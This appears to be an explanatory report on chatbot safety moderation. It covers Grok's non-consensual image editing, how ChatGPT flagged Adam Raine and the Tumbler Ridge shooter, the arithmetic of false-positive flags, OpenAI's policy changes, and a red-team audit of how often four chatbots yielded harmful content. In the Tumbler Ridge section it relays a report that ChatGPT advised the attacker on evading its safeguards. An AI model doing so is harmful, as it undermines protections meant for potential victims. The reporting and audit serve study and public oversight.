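The company gave Silverman a technical explanation, saying that people had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", which it then strengthened. The record partly supports this. The flood of images on X subsided once the company restricted the tool, so better filters clearly reduced the harm. But the Reuters reporters usually got what they asked for with requests in plain English, without circumventing any safeguards.

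OpenAI, Google and Meta already had filters that blocked the same requests, so xAI did not need a research breakthrough to do so. This is the strongest evidence against a purely technical explanation. Vergnolle cites reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The company's product choices included advertising a "spicy mode", putting the editor next to other people's photographs and at first responding to the outcry by restricting the tool to subscribers.

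Virginia will have to prove that the company made those choices to gain users. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes the state's complaint, which alleges that for the defendants "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The record engagement in January shows that X could benefit from the traffic, but not that anyone planned it. Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow nudity only for imaginary people.

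The abuse also has a history beyond any single company. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, studied CivitAI, a website where people share image generators and the pictures they make with them. Among more than 40 million images, the share the site rated unsuitable for general audiences rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. In a sample, female figures outnumbered male ones by about six to one. About 15 percent of the user-made add-ons for the generators were designed to imitate a particular person.

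Wagner and Cetinic also prompted CivitAI's ten most popular models with only the word "woman" or "man". The models mostly showed women naked and often showed men dressed for work. The site's users are not typical of the public, and automatic ratings wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. Even so, the demand for such images and the models' bias existed well before Grok's image editor arrived on X.

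Kale and colleagues acknowledge the objection that new safeguards may create "a false sense of technological solvability" while root causes get too little attention. They reply that policy and technical work have to go together. Grok's January restrictions illustrate both sides. They spared many women from public harassment on X, but the app continued to produce the same kind of picture in private. Filtering the app as well would still cover only one product. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the problem on X "goes much further than Grok" and that X blocked the group's attempt to study it.

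## ChatGPT and users at risk: what happens after a message is flagged

Grok's filters had to assess one request at a time. To protect a suicidal user, or a violent user's potential victims, an operator has to judge from a series of messages what the user may do next, then decide how to respond. Two sets of lawsuits accuse OpenAI of noticing danger in ChatGPT conversations and doing too little about it before people died.

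### From a score to an action

Chatbot moderation usually starts with a classifier that scores each message for several kinds of worrying content. A message might score 0.72 for self-harm and 0.03 for violence. The operator sets a threshold for each kind, and the system acts on messages that score above it. Lowering a threshold flags more people who are in danger, but also more people who aren't.

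An operator can use several thresholds, because a mistaken flag does more damage with some responses than with others.

| Response | Who decides | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or more careful answer | Software | An unhelpful reply |
| Details of a crisis line | Software | Mild annoyance |
| Human review | Software picks the conversation | A stranger reads private messages |
| Ban | Usually staff | The user loses the account |
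| Report to the police | Staff | Officers visit someone harmless |

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moves sensitive conversations to a more careful model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and that the system decides message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025).

When activity is flagged for possible violence, OpenAI staff review it in context, because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the person meant. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer examination or ban the user, who can appeal. They can also refer the case to the police.

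Context matters just as much for self-harm. The message "Thanks for everything, you've been a good friend" is harmless after an hour spent on a CV, but may be a goodbye after three weeks of despair. A classifier given only the latest message cannot distinguish the two cases.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of negligence, designing a defective product and failing to warn users.

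The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. According to the complaint, as reported by Tech Policy Press, 181 of those messages scored above 50 percent confidence and 23 scored above 90 percent. If these figures are right, the choice of threshold mattered a great deal, since a system that acted only above 90 percent would have acted on 23 messages, while one that acted above 50 percent would have acted on 181.

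The family also alleges that the share of his chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 percent in January to 17 percent in April. A count over several weeks would have revealed such a rise, however any single message scored. The classifier may also have missed signs of risk. Courthouse News reports the parents' claim that an image he sent on his last day scored 0 percent for self-harm risk.

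OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. Both sides' counts could be accurate. A hundred suggestions to seek help show that one safeguard kept activating, but they also suggest that it wasn't helping, and the system apparently had no stronger response.

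When the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training weaken. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* also quotes the company's admission that sometimes "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing".

A court has since coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, according to OpenAI. The Raines' account of what the company's systems detected remains an allegation.

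### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. The company's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after the police released her name.

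Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

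Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district have brought 41 lawsuits in California. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for the latest of them, saying the company had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they concern the province's policing, mental-health treatment, gun rules and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In November it argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

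One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist. Therapists in California have a duty to protect people their patients threaten, and he argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist.

The company also defends the chatbot's replies, saying that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The magazine Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT also advised the attacker on how to get around its safeguards. Outsiders should soon be able to judge these claims better, because on 3 December a federal judge ordered the release of most of the logs, except for passages about weapons and explosives (CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler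 Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The judge has not yet decided whether the lawsuits can go ahead.

Detection worked in June 2025. The software picked out the right account from hundreds of millions, and people read its messages. OpenAI then banned the account, which protected ChatGPT from a rule-breaker but did little to protect anyone she might attack, and a new account was enough to get around the ban.

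Nobody can know whether a report from OpenAI would have led the police to act differently and prevented the shooting. Officers had already been to the family's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The flag on that account looks like an obvious warning in hindsight, but reviewers see it among a very large number of flags, most of which may be mistaken even if the classifier is good.

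OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week.

Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These two rates are assumptions, since OpenAI has not published its own. The share of flags that are right is:

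*true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)*

The classifier correctly flags 1.08 million people and misses 120,000. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 798.8 million, or about 8 million people, so only about one flag in eight is correct.

The result is much worse for rarer dangers. The last two rows of the table below use invented frequencies, because nobody knows how many users are planning to attack someone.

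| Share of users in danger each week | True cases | Caught | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,080,000 | 8 million | 1 in 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 72,000 | 8 million | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in a million | 800 | 720 | 8 million | 1 in 11,000 |

A second check by human reviewers can make suicide flags reliable, but not flags for much rarer dangers. If reviewers are as accurate as the classifier and make different mistakes from it, more than 90 percent of the suicide flags that pass both checks will be correct. For a danger that affects one user in a million, the figure is still less than 1 percent. But reviewers will tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier, because both are reading the same ambiguous words. For example, both may mistake a crime writer's notes for a real plan.

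Reviewing nine million flags a week at one minute each would also take about 3,800 full-time staff. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material it had to read. A company can hire more reviewers or, more cheaply, raise the threshold so that fewer conversations reach them.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones. The same problem affects its estimate of 0.15 percent. If the detection behind that figure wrongly counted one user in a thousand, and OpenAI did not correct for it, about two-thirds of the counted cases would be mistakes. The company warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

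The arithmetic also weakens the comparison with a psychotherapist, who has a few dozen patients, knows them from hours of conversation and can ask a worrying one to come in the next day. But it doesn't excuse the Tumbler Ridge decision, because by then the reviewers were considering one account rather than eight million anonymous flags, and they had already judged it dangerous enough to ban.

### What OpenAI changed

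At the end of September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls. If the teenager agrees, a parent can link their account to the teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. A Washington Post columnist got around the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. The Tumbler Ridge attacker got around her ban in the same way.

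In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, such as the times of day when they are active. It gives people it estimates are under 18 a more restricted ChatGPT, and adults it misjudges can prove their age. This covers teenagers who lie about their birthday or whose parents never set up parental controls, though it will sometimes misclassify both teenagers and adults.

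The October 2025 update to GPT-5 changed the answers themselves. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing model answers, rating replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI reports three kinds of result for conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| Where OpenAI measured | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standard than the August version |
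| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | 91% met the standard, up from 77% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |

OpenAI also tested its models in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and says its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable. The test was worth adding because OpenAI had admitted, after the Raines sued, that its models could be less reliable in long conversations.

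The clinicians make these results more credible, but OpenAI recruited them and wrote the standard. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so part of any score depends on who is judging. All the figures describe what the model wrote, not whether users called a crisis line, spoke to a parent or were safer a month later.

OpenAI also changed its rules on contacting the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had made them more flexible because a dangerous person may never mention a target, a means and a time in a chat. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess hard cases. She added that under the new rules OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. Canada's AI minister then asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety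 reasons*).

The newest restrictions date from 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will also be more careful with information that someone could misuse when the user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. This is a change of method, because the system will consider recent chats as well as the latest message.

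### How protection varies between products

The best independent evidence on current products is *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), from McGill University's Media Ecosystem Observatory. Researchers tried 420 times to get harmful content from four companies' chatbots, using multi-turn conversations in English and French. The attempts covered six of the seven kinds of harm in a Canadian online safety bill, including encouraging children to harm themselves. About 35 percent of the attempts fully succeeded.

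The team tested most of the companies' models through both the public chat product and the programming interface for outside developers, which usually has fewer protections.

| Company | Attempts that succeeded through the programming interface | Through the public chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 2% | low, like the interface |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 62% | 38% |
| Google (Gemini) | 62% | 67% |
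| Meta (Meta AI) | not available to test | 5% |

A company that builds a companion app on one of these models starts with protections close to those in the middle column. Two apps that look alike in an app store could therefore respond very differently to a desperate teenager, and a parent would have no easy way to find out why.

Meta's public product did well because a classifier blocked requests before the model could answer, a method Steel and colleagues call blunt but effective. Claude mostly refused without needing much extra protection. Both results suggest that the permissive products had not reached a technical limit.

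The gap between ChatGPT's two figures is harder to interpret because the public product mostly ran a smaller model than the one the team tested through the programming interface. The extra safeguards, the different model or both could explain the gap. The five-point gap for Gemini is small enough to be due to chance.

The audit measured how well chatbots resisted people who were trying to get harmful material. It did not test how they respond to a frightened user who says plainly what is wrong, so a chatbot that blocked every mention of suicide would score well while leaving that person without help. Steel and colleagues chose to measure permissiveness because they think competition already discourages excessive caution, since users leave a chatbot that refuses too much, while few people hear about the users a chatbot harms.

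### The costs of acting on more flags

Showing a crisis-line number to eight people is worthwhile even if only one of them needs it, but sending police to all eight is harder to justify. A company should set a different threshold for each action, based on how much a correct response helps and how much a mistaken one hurts.

Some reports to law enforcement clearly help. In *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) relays a USA Today account of a Florida man who told ChatGPT about a plan to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Police checked on the woman, who had saved many harassing messages from him, and arrested him in May 2026. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The messages she had saved confirmed that the threat was real, which a chat log alone might not have done.

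Mistakes can be serious too. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. A mistaken report of violence could bring armed officers to the home of a confused or suicidal person. OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson, the law firm representing the Raines, presents this as an inadequate excuse. The worry is reasonable in general, but it is a weak defence of the decision about the Tumbler Ridge account.

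Users lose privacy even when nobody calls the police, because employees read conversations that users thought were private. Governments with the right legal papers can also obtain the stored conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests.

People who confide in a chatbot because it can't send anyone to their door may stop if it can, and this harm is the hardest to measure. In a 2020 study by Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber of 66 therapy patients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, 70 percent said they feared unwanted practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly being put in hospital against their will. In 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, though it later said it might contact the authorities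 about a teenager in imminent danger if it could not reach the parents. Telling parents can also be risky when the trouble is at home.

For self-harm, the case for doing more is strongest for the gentler responses: better answers, repeated offers of human help, and attention to patterns that build up over weeks. The case for reporting a user to the police is stronger when the user threatens another person, who has not agreed to the risk and may not know about it.

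### What automated moderation hides

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Without knowing how many conversations reviewers read, how many threats they missed and how many referrals proved justified, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few. Regular reports are due to start in early 2027.

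Robert Gorwa, Reuben Binns and Christian Katzenbach anticipated this difficulty in *Algorithmic Content Moderation* (2020), a study of how social networks automate decisions about copyright, terrorism and abusive speech. They argued that automation makes moderation, which was already secretive, even harder to understand and audit. It also complicates fairness, since a classifier's mistakes may affect some groups more than others. They also worried that automation hides the fact that these decisions are political, because once a system removes posts smoothly and at great scale, people stop noticing that somebody had to decide what counts as terrorism.

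The same is true of "imminent and credible risk", OpenAI's test for contacting the police. The test determines whose conversations strangers read and who gets a visit from the police, and a better classifier would not have settled how strict it should be. OpenAI, a private company, set the test and later loosened it. Canadians learned what the original test was only after eight people had died.

Trust and safety specialists still expect to need automation. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on six-hour workshops that researchers, most of them at Google, held with 43 specialists in child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. Participants in all five fields thought generative AI would help both attackers and defenders. They expected attackers to gain first, by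 producing harmful material faster than existing defences can handle, and defenders to catch up later. They hoped AI would find harmful content, assist investigations, support users and spare human moderators from seeing some of the worst material. The workshops collected specialists' expectations and did not measure how well such tools work.

Kelley and colleagues also found that the fields differ too much for a single approach. The same is true within a single chatbot, where a copied abuse image, a suicidal message and a planned shooting require different evidence and different responses. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to America's child-protection clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, hundreds of times the number of referrals it makes to police in a quarter. American law requires companies to report child abuse material they find, but OpenAI is arguing in court that it has no duty to report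 a threat of violence.

Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would bring consumer chatbots under an independent Digital Safety Commission and give their operators safety duties. Parliament could then debate in public some of the choices that OpenAI's staff made in private about the Tumbler Ridge account.
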